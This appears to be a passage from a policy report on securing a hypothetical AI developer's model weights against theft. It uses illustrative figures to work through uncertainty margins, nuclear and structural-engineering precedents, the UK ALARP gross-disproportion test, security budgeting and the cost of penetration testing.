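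Cheaper attacks also weaken deterrence. If AI cut the cost of a $200 million operation to $50 million, a thief who used to give up when the chance of success fell below 4% would continue until it fell below 1%. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws, so AI could make theft easier or harder overall. The invented developer dates every estimate of attempt rate and success probability, and updates them every six months and after each major model release, including its own.

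## Allowing for uncertainty in the estimate

At SL5, the hypothetical developer estimates a 3.25% annual chance of theft, just under its 4% ceiling. But its analysts calculated that figure from guesses about how often attackers will try and how often they will succeed. Better information might change the estimate to as little as 1% or as much as 15%, so whether SL5 meets the ceiling can depend on which number in that range the developer uses.

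### Three numbers from one estimate

Suppose, for illustration, that 3.25% is the analysts' median, meaning that they think the true figure is equally likely to be above or below it. They also see a 5% chance that it is more than five times as high, which puts the 95th percentile at about 16%. If they are as likely to be five times too high as five times too low, a lognormal distribution describes their beliefs. Its spread, σ, is ln 5 ÷ 1.645 = 0.978, because the 95th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. The mean and the chance of breaking the ceiling follow:

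Mean = 3.25% × exp(σ² ÷ 2) = 5.2%

Chance that the true figure exceeds 4% = 1 − Φ(ln(4 ÷ 3.25) ÷ σ) = 42%

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies less than x standard deviations above the middle.

| Number compared with the 4% ceiling | Value at SL5 | Verdict | Highest median that would pass | Safety factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.25% | Pass | 4% | 1 |
| Mean | 5.2% | Fail | 2.5% | 1.6 |
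| 95th percentile | 16% | Fail | 0.8% | 5 |

The mean is higher than the median because the errors are lopsided. If the true figure is five times the median, the analysts have understated the risk by 13 percentage points, but if it is a fifth of the median, they have overstated the risk by only 2.6 points.

The last column shows how far below the ceiling the median must be. With a safety factor of 5, the developer must design for a 0.8% annual chance of theft. If it keeps the same shares for each class of attacker, its targets per operation fall to 0.027% for OC3, 0.16% for OC4 and 2.0% for OC5. Under SL5, the chance of theft per operation would be at least three times the target for each class.

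Learning more about the risk, and so narrowing the range, would help the developer meet this rule as much as better defences would. If the 95th percentile were only twice the median, the mean would be 3.6% and SL5 would pass on the mean without any changes to the data centre.

### What each rule assumes

A median does not reflect how bad the bad cases are. The analysts could raise their 95th percentile from 16% to 30% without changing the median, so the median is a poor basis for a decision about rare disasters.

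The mean suits a single decision that aims to minimise expected loss. Suppose analysts think the annual probability of theft is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. Their overall probability of theft is then the mean, 5%, which is also the number they would use to set a fair bet. The hypothetical board limited the probability of losses in a year, so its tolerance is most naturally read as a limit on the mean.

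Planning for an upper bound such as the 95th percentile makes sense when underestimating the risk is worse than overestimating it. Suppose each percentage point of underestimation causes k times as much loss as each point of overestimation. The estimate that minimizes the expected loss is then the one with a k ÷ (k + 1) chance of being too high. This is the 95th percentile if underestimates are 19 times as harmful, and the median if both errors are equally harmful. The invented developer's mean falls at the 69th percentile, so planning for the mean implies a ratio of about 2.2.

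A better reason for a high ratio than the severity of a theft is that a developer can correct overspending on security by cutting the next year's budget, but may permanently lose control of the weights if it underspends. Severity does not by itself justify a high ratio, because the board has already allowed for it in its tolerance.

The other argument for using an upper bound is that it allows for a developer underestimating its own risk because it has an interest in the result. But the developer could also report too narrow a range. If the analysts claimed that their 95th percentile was only 1.2 times the median, the upper bound would be 3.9% and SL5 would pass. A regulator could prevent this by imposing a fixed factor of 5 whatever range the developer reports, though developers would then get no credit for better evidence. It seems better to have outsiders set the range where suitable ones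 exist.

The hypothetical board chooses the mean before it sees the estimate, and an outside panel sets the range. SL5 fails, so the developer has to cut its risk by about a quarter.

### Margins in reactors, buildings and AI policy

American nuclear regulators also use the mean. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) explains how reactor operators should compare the results of a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) with the NRC's guidelines. The safety goals refer to means, and the mean reflects the whole distribution rather than only its midpoint. In typical reactor studies, the mean falls between the 70th and 80th percentiles, so using it adds a modest margin. Operators should also test how the result changes under different assumptions, according to the guidance, because a single number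 cannot convey everything in a distribution.

This precedent gives weaker support for a theft ceiling. According to NRC (1999), goals set on the mean account for uncertainty only implicitly, and NRC staff wanted the policy to say that every safety decision must consider all types of uncertainty. The NRC also directed its staff to state in the policy that safety goals are "goals" and not limits. The invented developer has therefore broken a rule, while a reactor whose mean is slightly too high has only missed a goal.

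Structural engineers put margins on the inputs instead. *Eurocodes reliability basics* (Techniques de l'Ingénieur) recounts that older building codes used one overall coefficient to cover everything the designer didn't know. The Eurocodes, Europe's common standards for structural design, use separate "partial factors". The engineer starts with a cautious value for each quantity, typically a strength that 95% of specimens exceed and a wind or snow load with a 2% chance of being exceeded in a year, then divides the strength by one factor and multiplies the load by another (Köhler 2020, *Calibration*). With illustrative factors of 1.25 and 1.5, a beam with a strength of 100 and a load of 50 would pass, because 100 ÷ 1.25 = 80 is more than 50 × 1.5 = 75.

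Code writers choose these factors to reach a target reliability. For the middle of three classes of structure, the Eurocodes recommend a level that corresponds to about one failure in 14,000 over 50 years. *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2025) describes a continuing discussion of both the targets and the factors for the next generation of the codes, even though engineers have long experience of steel and concrete. Nobody has comparable records for weight theft, so one overall factor, though cruder, is easier to defend than a separate factor for each input, which would imply precision that the developer could not support.

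The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to include a margin but says only that it must be "appropriate". The margin must allow for errors in assessments, protections that fail, and models that become more capable after they are assessed. Signatories must explain their margins to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, and describe the conditions under which their reasoning would no longer hold. The code doesn't specify a percentile, so a developer could argue that the gap between a 3.25% median and a 4% ceiling is a large enough margin. Signing is voluntary, and the European Commission presents the code as one way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act.

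In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues at Berkeley (2025) say that a developer may compare either the mean or the upper end of a confidence interval with the threshold, depending on its statistical approach. They give firmer advice on where to set the threshold. For a model whose weights the developer intends to publish, they suggest limiting weapons-related ability to about halfway to a human expert's level, instead of at that level. Lowering the limit has the same effect as raising the estimate, and a published limit is harder to change without others noticing.

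### The chance that the calculation itself is wrong

The lognormal range covers errors in the inputs, but the method may be wrong too. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability of disaster holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The overall probability has two parts:

Overall probability = P(model sound) × estimate + P(model unsound) × fallback

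The fallback is the probability of disaster if the argument is unsound. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

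Suppose the invented developer is 90% confident in its model and would put the annual chance of theft at 20% if the model were wrong:

0.9 × 3.25% + 0.1 × 20% = 4.9%

SL5 now fails even though the calculation started from the median. For SL5 to pass with the same fallback, the developer would have to be at least 95.5% confident in its model.

Ord and colleagues divide the possible faults in an estimate into faults of theory, model and calculation. For theft, the theory includes the assumption that attacks arrive independently at a steady rate. The model includes the list of attackers and routes, which might omit a supplier with access to the weights. The calculation includes every formula in the spreadsheet. If the developer were 98% sure of the theory, 94% sure of the model given that theory, and 98% sure of the calculation, it would be about 90% sure that all three were right.

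Even skilled people make enough mistakes to justify some doubt. Ord and colleagues cite a study that found errors in about 11% of statistical results sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, mostly from rounding and copying. They also cite audits of working spreadsheets that found error rates of around 88%. These figures make near-certainty about a theft model hard to defend, but they do not establish that the model has a 10% chance of serious error, because many of the errors would not change a conclusion.

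Ord and colleagues say the correction matters mainly for very low estimates. With a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw, it would raise the developer's estimate only from 3.25% to 3.27%. The correction is large here because the developer thinks a flaw is much more likely than that. It is also less clear whether the correction should raise or lower the estimate. If a calculation gives one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher, but an analyst who arrived at 3.25% might have exaggerated the threat. With a fallback of 1%, the overall probability would fall to 3.0%. The developer therefore needs to get the fallback from a source other than the calculation it doubts, such as security specialists who estimate the yearly chance of theft directly, without seeing that calculation.

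Doubt about the model also sets a minimum for the overall probability. With a 10% chance of error and a 20% fallback estimate, the overall probability cannot fall below 2%, even if new defences reduce the calculated estimate to zero. Physicists faced an extreme version of this problem over fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a dangerous black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning must be far greater than that, so an even lower calculated probability would not be more reassuring.

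A second analysis lowers the floor if its chance of being unsound is independent of the first's. If each has a 10% chance of being unsound, both are unsound only 1% of the time. If both give 3.25%, the overall probability is 3.4%, which passes. In practice, two teams would probably rely on the same few experts and the same sparse incident reports, so the improvement would be smaller.

The developer should also avoid counting the same doubt twice. Applying the correction to the 5.2% mean gives 6.7%. That figure is right if the range reflects only uncertainty in the inputs, but too high if the panel had already widened the range because it distrusted the model.

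### How margins go wrong

The most common mistake is to add a margin to every input. Suppose three independent quantities multiply to give the estimate, and each has a 95th percentile 2.5 times its median. An analyst who uses the 95th percentile of all three raises the estimate almost sixteenfold, from 3.25% to 51%. But all three are unlikely to be that high at once, so the 95th percentile of the product is only 16%, and the chance that the true figure exceeds 51% is about one in 460. The analyst may believe that 51% is a 95% bound, while the company pays for security based on a far more cautious estimate than its board requested.

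*Results of compliance assessments*, part of the US rules on nuclear waste disposal, avoids this by requiring computers to draw random samples from the entire range of each uncertain quantity. The same method works for theft, as long as the simulation accounts for errors that occur together. If one overconfident expert estimated all three quantities, the estimates may all be too low for the same reason, and 51% could be the correct 95th percentile after all.

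Ignoring such shared errors can also make the mean too low. Drouin and colleagues give the example of two reactor valves that fail independently but whose failure rates engineers estimate from the same data. Multiplying the two mean rates gives 2.3 failures in a million, but the correct mean is 6 in a million. Suppose analysts think a type of security layer is equally likely to let through 2% or 18% of operations. Two layers of that type have the same rate, so together they let through either 0.04% or 3.24%, for an average of 1.64%. Multiplying the two layers' average rates, 10% each, gives only 1%.

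A developer can also choose its margin to get the result it wants. The invented developer's ceiling lies at the 58th percentile of its estimate, so a team that tried the 95th percentile, then the 75th, then the 55th would find that SL5 passes at the 55th. Choosing the percentile in advance prevents this. The EU code partly addresses the problem by requiring signatories to describe their acceptance criteria in a safety framework and to explain each change in a dated log. The AI Office can then see that a developer has relaxed its margin, but the log does not stop the developer from relaxing it.

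The absence of a known theft is also weak evidence of a low rate. To rule out a 4% annual risk with 95% confidence, the hypothetical developer would need 74 years without a known theft, assuming it would notice every theft. If it would notice only one in five, it would need more than 370 years.

### When more study is worth buying

Raman and colleagues recommend further work to narrow the confidence interval whenever it overlaps the threshold. The middle 90% of the invented developer's estimate runs from 0.65% to 16%, so it would qualify for further work. But whether a study is worth its cost depends on whether the result could change a decision, so overlap alone isn't enough to justify one.

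To simplify the range, suppose there is a 60% chance that the true annual probability of theft at SL5 is 2% and a 40% chance that it is 10%. The mean is still 5.2%. Suppose also that running the model for a year would earn $1 billion and that a theft would cost everyone combined $20 billion on average. These figures are illustrative and leave out the model's other benefits.

Without further study, the expected loss from theft is 5.2% of $20 billion, or $1.04 billion. That is more than the model would earn, so the best choice is not to run it, and the net gain is zero. A perfect study would reveal the true probability first. In the 60% of cases where it is 2%, the expected loss is $0.4 billion and running the model gains $0.6 billion. In the other cases the developer would leave the model off. The study is therefore worth:

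0.6 × $0.6 billion = $360 million

Real studies make mistakes. If this one gives the right answer 80% of the time, it will correctly clear a safe model in 48% of all cases, for a gain of $0.6 billion, and wrongly clear a dangerous one in 8%, for a loss of $1 billion. Its value falls to:

0.48 × $0.6 billion − 0.08 × $1 billion = $208 million

A study of this quality would be well worth $20 million but not $250 million. Delay adds to the cost if the model would otherwise be earning money. The best input to study is the one that contributes most to the range, among those that can realistically be investigated. For instance, hiring attackers to test the defences can improve estimates of how likely an attack is to succeed, but it reveals little about how often a foreign government will try.

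No study is worth buying when every plausible result leads to the same choice. At SL3, where the estimate is 38.1%, the developer already knows enough to reject the defences. This is also why a company may not want to investigate. If the invented developer counted only its own $2 billion share of the loss, it would run the model even at a 10% risk, because it would expect to earn $1 billion and lose only $0.2 billion. The study would then be worth nothing to the developer, although it would be worth $208 million to everyone together.

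## Deciding which further controls must be paid for

A developer barely under its theft ceiling might still be able to halve the remaining risk for very little money, but the ceiling alone gives it no reason to do so. British safety law addresses this problem with a standard called ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires companies to keep reducing a risk until the next step would cost far more than it is worth. Applied to model theft, the standard determines which further security measures a developer must pay for.

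### The 1949 judgment

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal had to decide what "reasonably practicable" meant. A miner had died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, which quotes the judgment, the mine's owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a precaution only if it shows a "gross disproportion" between the two. Bampton (2025), in slides for the British Occupational Hygiene Society, quotes a further line requiring the owner to make this calculation before the accident.

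Ordinary cost-benefit analysis rejects a measure as soon as its cost exceeds its benefit. Under ALARP, the company must pay even when the cost exceeds the benefit by a wide margin, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. The company also carries the burden of proof, so if nobody can show whether a measure is worth its cost, the company has to adopt it. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not.

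Most companies never do this calculation. HSE expects them to start with established good practice, meaning standards it recognises as satisfying the law. A company that wants to use an alternative must show that it works at least as well. Where a technology is too new to have its own good practice, the company follows whatever existing practice applies, then looks for further measures and weighs each one from first principles.

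AI developers are in that position. RAND's lists of measures are the nearest thing to good practice for protecting weights, but RAND is not a regulator. HSE also describes it as a common fallacy about ALARP that a standard becomes compulsory because a few ambitious companies adopt it. If one developer implemented SL5, that alone would not oblige the others to follow.

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for chemical plants and other sites with major accident hazards, reduces the first-principles step to two questions. The operator asks what more it could do to reduce the risk, then asks about each measure, "Why have I not done it?" An AI developer could ask the same questions and record its reason for rejecting each measure.

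### Three regions of risk

The weight given to a control's cost depends on how large the risk already is. In 1987, Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE did so for nuclear power, and in 2001 extended the framework to all industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (R2P2). The framework divides risks into three regions.

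| Region | What the company must do | Role of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Reduce the risk or stop the activity | Almost none |
| Tolerable if ALARP | Adopt every further measure it cannot show to be grossly disproportionate | Can excuse a measure, if the disproportion is gross |
| Broadly acceptable | Keep to up-to-date good practice | Regulators rarely press for more |

For individual deaths, the boundaries are the British numerical limits already described. A developer can use its own risk tolerance as the upper boundary.

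### How large a disproportion is "gross"

HSE has never defined "gross" and says there is no simple formula for ALARP, but its inspectors used a disproportion factor, the ratio of cost to benefit above which a company may refuse a safety measure. If a measure costs £4 million for each death it prevents, and HSE values preventing a death at £1 million, the ratio is 4. The company must adopt the measure if the factor is 10 but may refuse it if the factor is 3.

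HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for inspectors of hazardous installations, set the factor at 1 or perhaps 2 for risks close to broadly acceptable, and at 10 or more at the boundary with the unacceptable region. It left the values in between to professional judgement. HSE's evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry had suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* reports that the nuclear industry in practice uses 10 at the upper boundary and 1 at the lower.

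These are regulators' working figures, and the judges in *Edwards* gave no number. HSE has since withdrawn its guidance for hazardous installations and for major accident sites, which contained its most detailed advice on factors. It has also moved R2P2 to the National Archives, but it is republishing the three regions as webpages and does not intend to change the principles (HSE, 2025). Meanwhile, it is reviewing its 2001 ALARP guidelines for inspectors. A developer can therefore cite the regions and the gross disproportion test as current British policy, but should present a factor of 10 as its own choice, supported by regulatory precedent.

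### The dispute over the test

The Taskforce, an independent panel that the British government commissioned in 2025, thinks nuclear regulation shows how ALARP goes wrong. It describes a ratchet in which companies and regulators focus on "as low as" and forget "reasonably practicable". In one of its examples, the designers of a Japanese reactor added expensive air filters during the British approval process, which reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. Companies often accept such demands because arguing with the regulator looks like more work than complying.

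The Taskforce also doubts the legal basis for requiring "gross" disproportion. Some early judgments asked only whether a precaution was disproportionate, and in a 2011 Supreme Court case Lord Mance called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. Lawyers disagree about whether that remark binds other courts. The Taskforce recommended replacing the test with a list of factors, including the hazard, its likelihood, the number of people at risk, the cost, and whether the measure would prevent a desirable activity. The law firm Burges Salmon supports the recommended test. Nail (2025), who works at the firm, notes in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* that the test is substantively identical to one the firm proposed.

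The UK government accepted the complaint but chose a different remedy. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), it promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry, to consult by the summer and to finish by the end of the year. An expert panel would clarify how the industry should apply the three regions, but the framework itself would not change. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported in September that some clarifications, including those on definitions of risk, were more than 90 days late.

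Opponents think the reforms go too far. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex, in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), argue that the reforms rest on assumption instead of evidence and play down safety risks. 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration* (2026) discusses how much regulatory independence the reforms might take away. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) takes a middle position. It defends the standard and wants people to apply it better, but admits that industry and regulators have sometimes interpreted it in ways that led to disproportionate results.

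The Taskforce's examples mostly concern very small risks. They are good evidence against pressing a company to cut a risk that is already close to zero, but weaker evidence against applying a demanding test to a company whose risk is just below its upper limit, as the invented developer's is.

### The test applied to the invented developer

The invented developer's figures remain illustrative. At SL4 its annual theft probability is 13.5%, more than three times the 4% ceiling, which puts SL4 in the unacceptable region. SL5 would cost $8 billion a year more than SL4 and cut the probability to 3.25%:

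Benefit = (13.5% − 3.25%) × $20 billion = $2.05 billion

Ratio of cost to benefit = $8 billion ÷ $2.05 billion = 3.9

Cost cannot justify accepting a risk in the unacceptable region, so the developer may not keep the model at SL4. It may either pay $8 billion for SL5 or decide that the model is not worth that expense and give it up. This holds even though SL5 would fail a cost-benefit test, with or without a disproportion factor of 3. Using means instead of medians would raise the benefit to roughly $3 billion, which is still far less than the cost.

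An economist could fairly object that the developer is paying $78 billion for each theft it prevents, when the average theft costs $20 billion. The board would reply that it chose a tolerance stricter than the average loss would justify because it especially wants to avoid the largest losses. If $78 billion seems absurd, the board should relax the tolerance openly and explain why to the people who bear the risk. Letting managers skip controls in a particular year because of their cost would relax the tolerance without anyone having decided to.

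This board judges by the mean, which is 5.2% at SL5, so the developer needs extra measures to reach 4%. At this stage it should look for the cheapest combination that closes the gap, regardless of the value of the harm avoided. British nuclear practice allows one narrow exception. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, a plant that exceeds its upper risk limit may keep running if no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term and the operator has a clear plan to reduce the risk quickly. The Office for Nuclear Regulation can still shut the plant down.

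Suppose the extra measures bring the mean to exactly 4%. The risk is now tolerable if ALARP, and the comparison of cost with benefit begins. The security team proposes a further measure that costs $1 billion a year and cuts the annual theft probability by one percentage point:

Benefit = 1% × $20 billion = $0.2 billion

Ratio = $1 billion ÷ $0.2 billion = 5

The developer must buy the control if the factor is 10, but may refuse if it is 3. HSE's old guidance suggests using 10 here, because 4% is right at the upper boundary.

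The factor should then fall as the risk does, but HSE conceded that how it falls was "still unclear". Its guidance placed the lower boundary for accidents with many deaths at about a hundredth of the upper one, which for the invented developer would be 0.04% a year. If the factor falls from 10 to 1 in a straight line between 4% and 0.04%, it is 3.2 at a risk of 1%. If it falls by an equal amount for each tenfold cut in risk, it is 7.3. A measure with a ratio of 5 would be optional in the first case and compulsory in the second, so the board needs to choose how the factor falls before anyone proposes a measure.

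### Delay, savings and risk moved elsewhere

Under the 1949 judgment, the sacrifice includes time and trouble as well as money, and for an AI developer the time and trouble may be the larger part. Suppose the $1 billion measure also makes researchers work through a slower interface, and the developer values the delay at $1.2 billion a year. The total sacrifice is then $2.2 billion and the ratio rises from 5 to 11, so the developer may refuse the measure even at a factor of 10.

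The cost of delay should be counted, because leaving it out would understate the cost of security. But the estimate comes from the developer, which has the most reason to avoid the measure, and a small exaggeration can be enough to do so. In this example, any figure above $1 billion would suffice. The burden of proof helps, because the developer has to support its figure with evidence, for example by timing a research team that tries the interface for a month. Lost sales can also overstate the harm to society, since customers waiting for one company's model can often use another's in the meantime.

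The ratio of cost to benefit also depends on how the developer's own savings are counted. In its guidance for hazardous installations, HSE subtracts the company's own gains from the cost. The one-point measure saves the developer $20 million in expected losses and everyone else $180 million, so the ratio becomes $980 million ÷ $180 million, or 5.4. HSE's guidance for major accident sites allows the benefit to include the company's avoided losses, which gives $1 billion ÷ $200 million, or 5. The difference is small here but would matter for a measure close to the limit.

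A measure may also move risk to somebody else. In HSE's example, a factory replaces one large tank of a dangerous chemical with many drums. The neighbours are safer, but workers now have to handle the drums, so the factory must deduct their added risk from the benefit. A developer's stronger defences might similarly send thieves to a rival. If half of the prevented thefts happen instead at a company with an equally dangerous model, the one-point measure is worth $0.1 billion and its ratio doubles to 10.

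HSE counts transferred risk only to the extent that the company controls it, and the hypothetical developer has no control over a rival's defences. On that reading, the developer could ignore the risk that attackers would turn to the rival instead, and it would have to buy the measure. A regulator responsible for both companies might protect the public more by putting the same effort into the one with weaker defences.

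### Building a control budget

Developers rarely consider one measure at a time. A control budget lists the measures the developer must buy and their total cost, but overlap between measures makes it harder to draw up. Suppose the invented developer, still at 4%, has three cheaper options. A stricter limit on outgoing data would cost $400 million a year, monitoring of outgoing traffic $300 million, and two-person supervision of anyone who handles the weights $600 million. The data limit and the traffic monitoring would mostly stop the same thefts.

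| Measures adopted | Cost per year | Annual theft probability | Value of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 4.0% | $0 |
| Monitoring | $300 million | 3.0% | $200 million |
| Data limit | $400 million | 2.8% | $240 million |
| Supervision | $600 million | 3.2% | $160 million |
| Data limit and monitoring | $700 million | 2.6% | $280 million |
| Monitoring and supervision | $900 million | 2.2% | $360 million |
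| Data limit and supervision | $1,000 million | 2.0% | $400 million |
| All three | $1,300 million | 1.8% | $440 million |

Adding up the separate effects would predict a theft probability of 1.0% with all three measures. The true figure is 1.8%.

The obvious procedure is to buy the measure with the lowest ratio, recalculate the others, and repeat. With a factor of 4, the developer buys monitoring first, at a ratio of 1.5. The data limit then removes only 0.4 points instead of 1.2, so its ratio rises from 1.7 to 5. Supervision deals mainly with insiders, so its ratio stays at 3.75 and the developer buys it next. The procedure then stops at 2.2%.

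That answer is wrong. Replacing monitoring with the data limit would cost $100 million more and remove another 0.2 points, worth $40 million, so the ratio of cost to benefit is 2.5. The developer therefore has to make the switch, which brings the probability of theft to 2.0%. HSE told its inspectors to judge every combination against the same starting point, and not to accept a less protective option because it was significantly cheaper. Three measures give only eight combinations to check, but 20 give more than a million, so a developer with that many would need software to search them or would first have to group measures that act on the same route.

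At a factor of 10, which applies near the ceiling, the developer buys all three. The last one, monitoring, costs $300 million and removes 0.2 points, a ratio of 7.5. These purchases leave less risk for the earlier $1 billion measure to remove. If that measure removes a quarter of the remaining risk, it now cuts 0.45 points instead of one, and its ratio rises from 5 to 11. That is above 10, so the developer can refuse it. Buying that measure first would have wasted much of the $1 billion.

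Companies often work in the opposite order. The finance department sets the security budget, and the security team then spends it as well as it can. With $900 million, the best choice in the table is monitoring and supervision. This is a sensible way to spend a fixed sum, but the company must also justify the sum. Under ALARP, the finance department would have to show that the additional $400 million is grossly disproportionate to the 0.4 points of risk it would remove. At a ratio of 5, it could not show this near the ceiling.

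### The Gordon–Loeb rule

Corporate security managers are more likely to know an opposing rule, which limits spending. In 2002, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published a model of how much a firm should spend to protect its information. In the two families of cases they studied, the firm should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it would expect without that spending.

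The figure is 1/e, where e is about 2.718, and one of those families shows where it comes from. Let D be the expected annual loss with no extra spending, and suppose that spending z reduces it to D × exp(−kz), where k measures how productive the spending is. Each further dollar then buys less than the last. The firm wants the largest net gain:

Net gain = D × (1 − exp(−kz)) − z

The gain is largest when the last dollar spent reduces expected loss by one dollar, which happens at z = ln(kD) ÷ k. As a share of D, the best spending is ln(kD) ÷ (kD). This share is small both when security is unproductive, because little spending is worthwhile, and when it is very productive, because a little spending is enough. The share peaks at 1/e, when kD equals e.

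At SL3, the invented developer's own expected loss is 38.1% of $2 billion, or $0.76 billion a year, so the rule would cap its extra spending at $0.28 billion. That is too little for SL4, which costs $1.5 billion. If the developer counted the full $20 billion loss, the cap would rise to $2.8 billion, which is enough for SL4 but far less than the $9.5 billion needed to go from SL3 to SL5.

The bound assumes that the firm counts only its own losses, cares only about their average, and faces a threat that stays the same whatever the firm does. Gordon and Loeb also excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets. The theft of a dangerous model's weights violates nearly all of these conditions.

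The rule is less general than its popularity suggests. In 2006 Jan Willemson constructed a case that fits the model's basic assumptions but has an optimal spend of 50% of the expected loss, and he showed that relaxing those assumptions slightly could bring the figure close to 100%. Such high spending can be optimal when a large security project gives little protection until it is complete. Isolating a network is an example, because one forgotten outside connection may leave it barely safer than an ordinary network.

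The 37% bound helps a shareholder judge whether the company is overspending on its own protection, but it can't serve as a limit on what the company owes other people.

### Whether the test suits deliberate attack

HSE developed its approach for accidents, and critics can object that it fails when the harm is deliberate. One difficulty is that attackers switch routes. If two routes are equally easy, hardening only one gains nothing. A developer that tests each measure separately will therefore find a cost with no benefit and reject both, even if together they would prevent most thefts. The answer is again to test combinations, but here the measures are worth more together than apart, and a team will miss this if it dismisses individually weak measures before testing them together.

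The benefit is also hard to price. HSE accepted that estimates of accident frequency may be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and attack rates are at least as uncertain. If serious attempts on the invented developer's weights are ten times rarer than it thinks, the one-point measure has a cost-to-benefit ratio of 50 and looks grossly wasteful. If they are ten times more frequent, the ratio is about 0.5 and the measure would pass even an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

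Rare disasters make this worse, because the calculation then depends mostly on a guess about an event that has never happened. In the developer's loss estimates, 4.5% of thefts account for $13 billion of the $20 billion average loss. If the worst loss were $10,000 billion instead of $1,000 billion, the average would be $65 billion and the one-point measure's ratio would fall from 5 to 1.5.

HSE's approach partly answers this by invoking the precautionary principle when serious harm is plausible and the uncertainty is too great for cost-benefit analysis to rule out a measure with confidence. The company should then adopt measures that look reasonable on their face. This suits model theft, where the developer holds most of the evidence and bears a small part of the loss. But it also encourages the steady tightening of requirements that the Taskforce complains of, because a security team can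 always imagine a more capable spy. The test therefore needs an outside limit on which attackers to consider, such as RAND's OC5 class.

British law has not settled on one approach to deliberate attack. Under the Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003, a nuclear operator must follow a security plan that ONR has approved. For sensitive nuclear information, the closest equivalent to model weights, the regulations call for arrangements that minimise the risk of loss or theft, and they do not mention gross disproportion. A regulator that approves plans must know enough to judge them, but it doesn't have to argue about the price of each theft.

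The Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025, often called Martyn's Law, uses the ALARP wording for public venues where at least 200 people may gather. Those responsible for these venues must have procedures, so far as is reasonably practicable, for evacuating people or locking the doors during an attack. Where 800 or more may gather, they must also take reasonably practicable steps to make the premises less vulnerable. The government allowed at least two years between the Act's passage in April 2025 and the start of these duties.

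The Act shows that lawmakers consider "reasonably practicable" a workable standard for security against terrorists. It also avoids the hardest estimate, how likely an attack is, by categorizing venues according to how many people could be there. An AI law could similarly base a minimum set of security measures on a model's capabilities and require developers to apply the gross disproportion test only to measures beyond that minimum. The invented developer would then have to build SL5 because of what its model can do, even if it estimated that there would be few attacks.

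## Testing whether the required security has been reached

The hypothetical developer has set its targets and budget, but it still has to test whether its finished defences limit OC4 operations to a 0.82% success rate, because buying a security measure does not show that it works. The developer's figures remain illustrative.

### How many failed attacks would be enough

The most direct test is to hire people to steal the weights. The chance that n independent operations all fail is again (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the success probability of each. Testers can rule out any value of p that would make such a run of failures less than 5% likely. The highest value they cannot rule out is called the 95% upper bound:

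p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996), rounded up. To show that no more than 0.82% of OC4 operations would succeed, the developer needs about 366 failed operations (3 ÷ 0.0082). The next table gives the cost of the tests, using the top of RAND's budget range for each class.

| Class | Target | Failed operations needed | Cost of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC3 | 0.14% | About 2,140 | $2.1 billion |
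| OC4 | 0.82% | About 366 | $3.7 billion |
| OC5 | 10.2% | About 28 | $28 billion |

The total cost is about $34 billion, more than four times the extra annual cost of SL5. Each OC4 test would take 100 people a year, so the OC4 tests alone would take 36,600 person-years, and thieves will want the model for only two years.

Cheaper tests count for less. The testers have to be as capable as the real attacker, and most security firms lack a state's stock of unknown software flaws. Testers also can't threaten an employee's family or spend three years getting an agent hired. A two-week test covers only part of a campaign. If a real OC4 campaign makes 50 attempts to get in, 366 campaigns amount to 18,300 attempts, and a team that has made 100 attempts has simulated only two campaigns. The tests also aren't independent if the same team tries its favourite methods every time.

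A developer might be able to afford five full OC4 tests. If the attackers fail in all five, the upper bound on their chance of success is 45%, which is above the 15% the developer assumed for SL3. Even ten failed attacks would prove little, because defences that let through 5% of operations would stop all ten 60% of the time.

A successful test is far more informative than a failed one. Statistically, the developer could allow for one success by running about 578 operations instead of 366. In practice, it would fix the vulnerability and restart the count, because the earlier failures were against defences that no longer exist.

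### What other evidence adds

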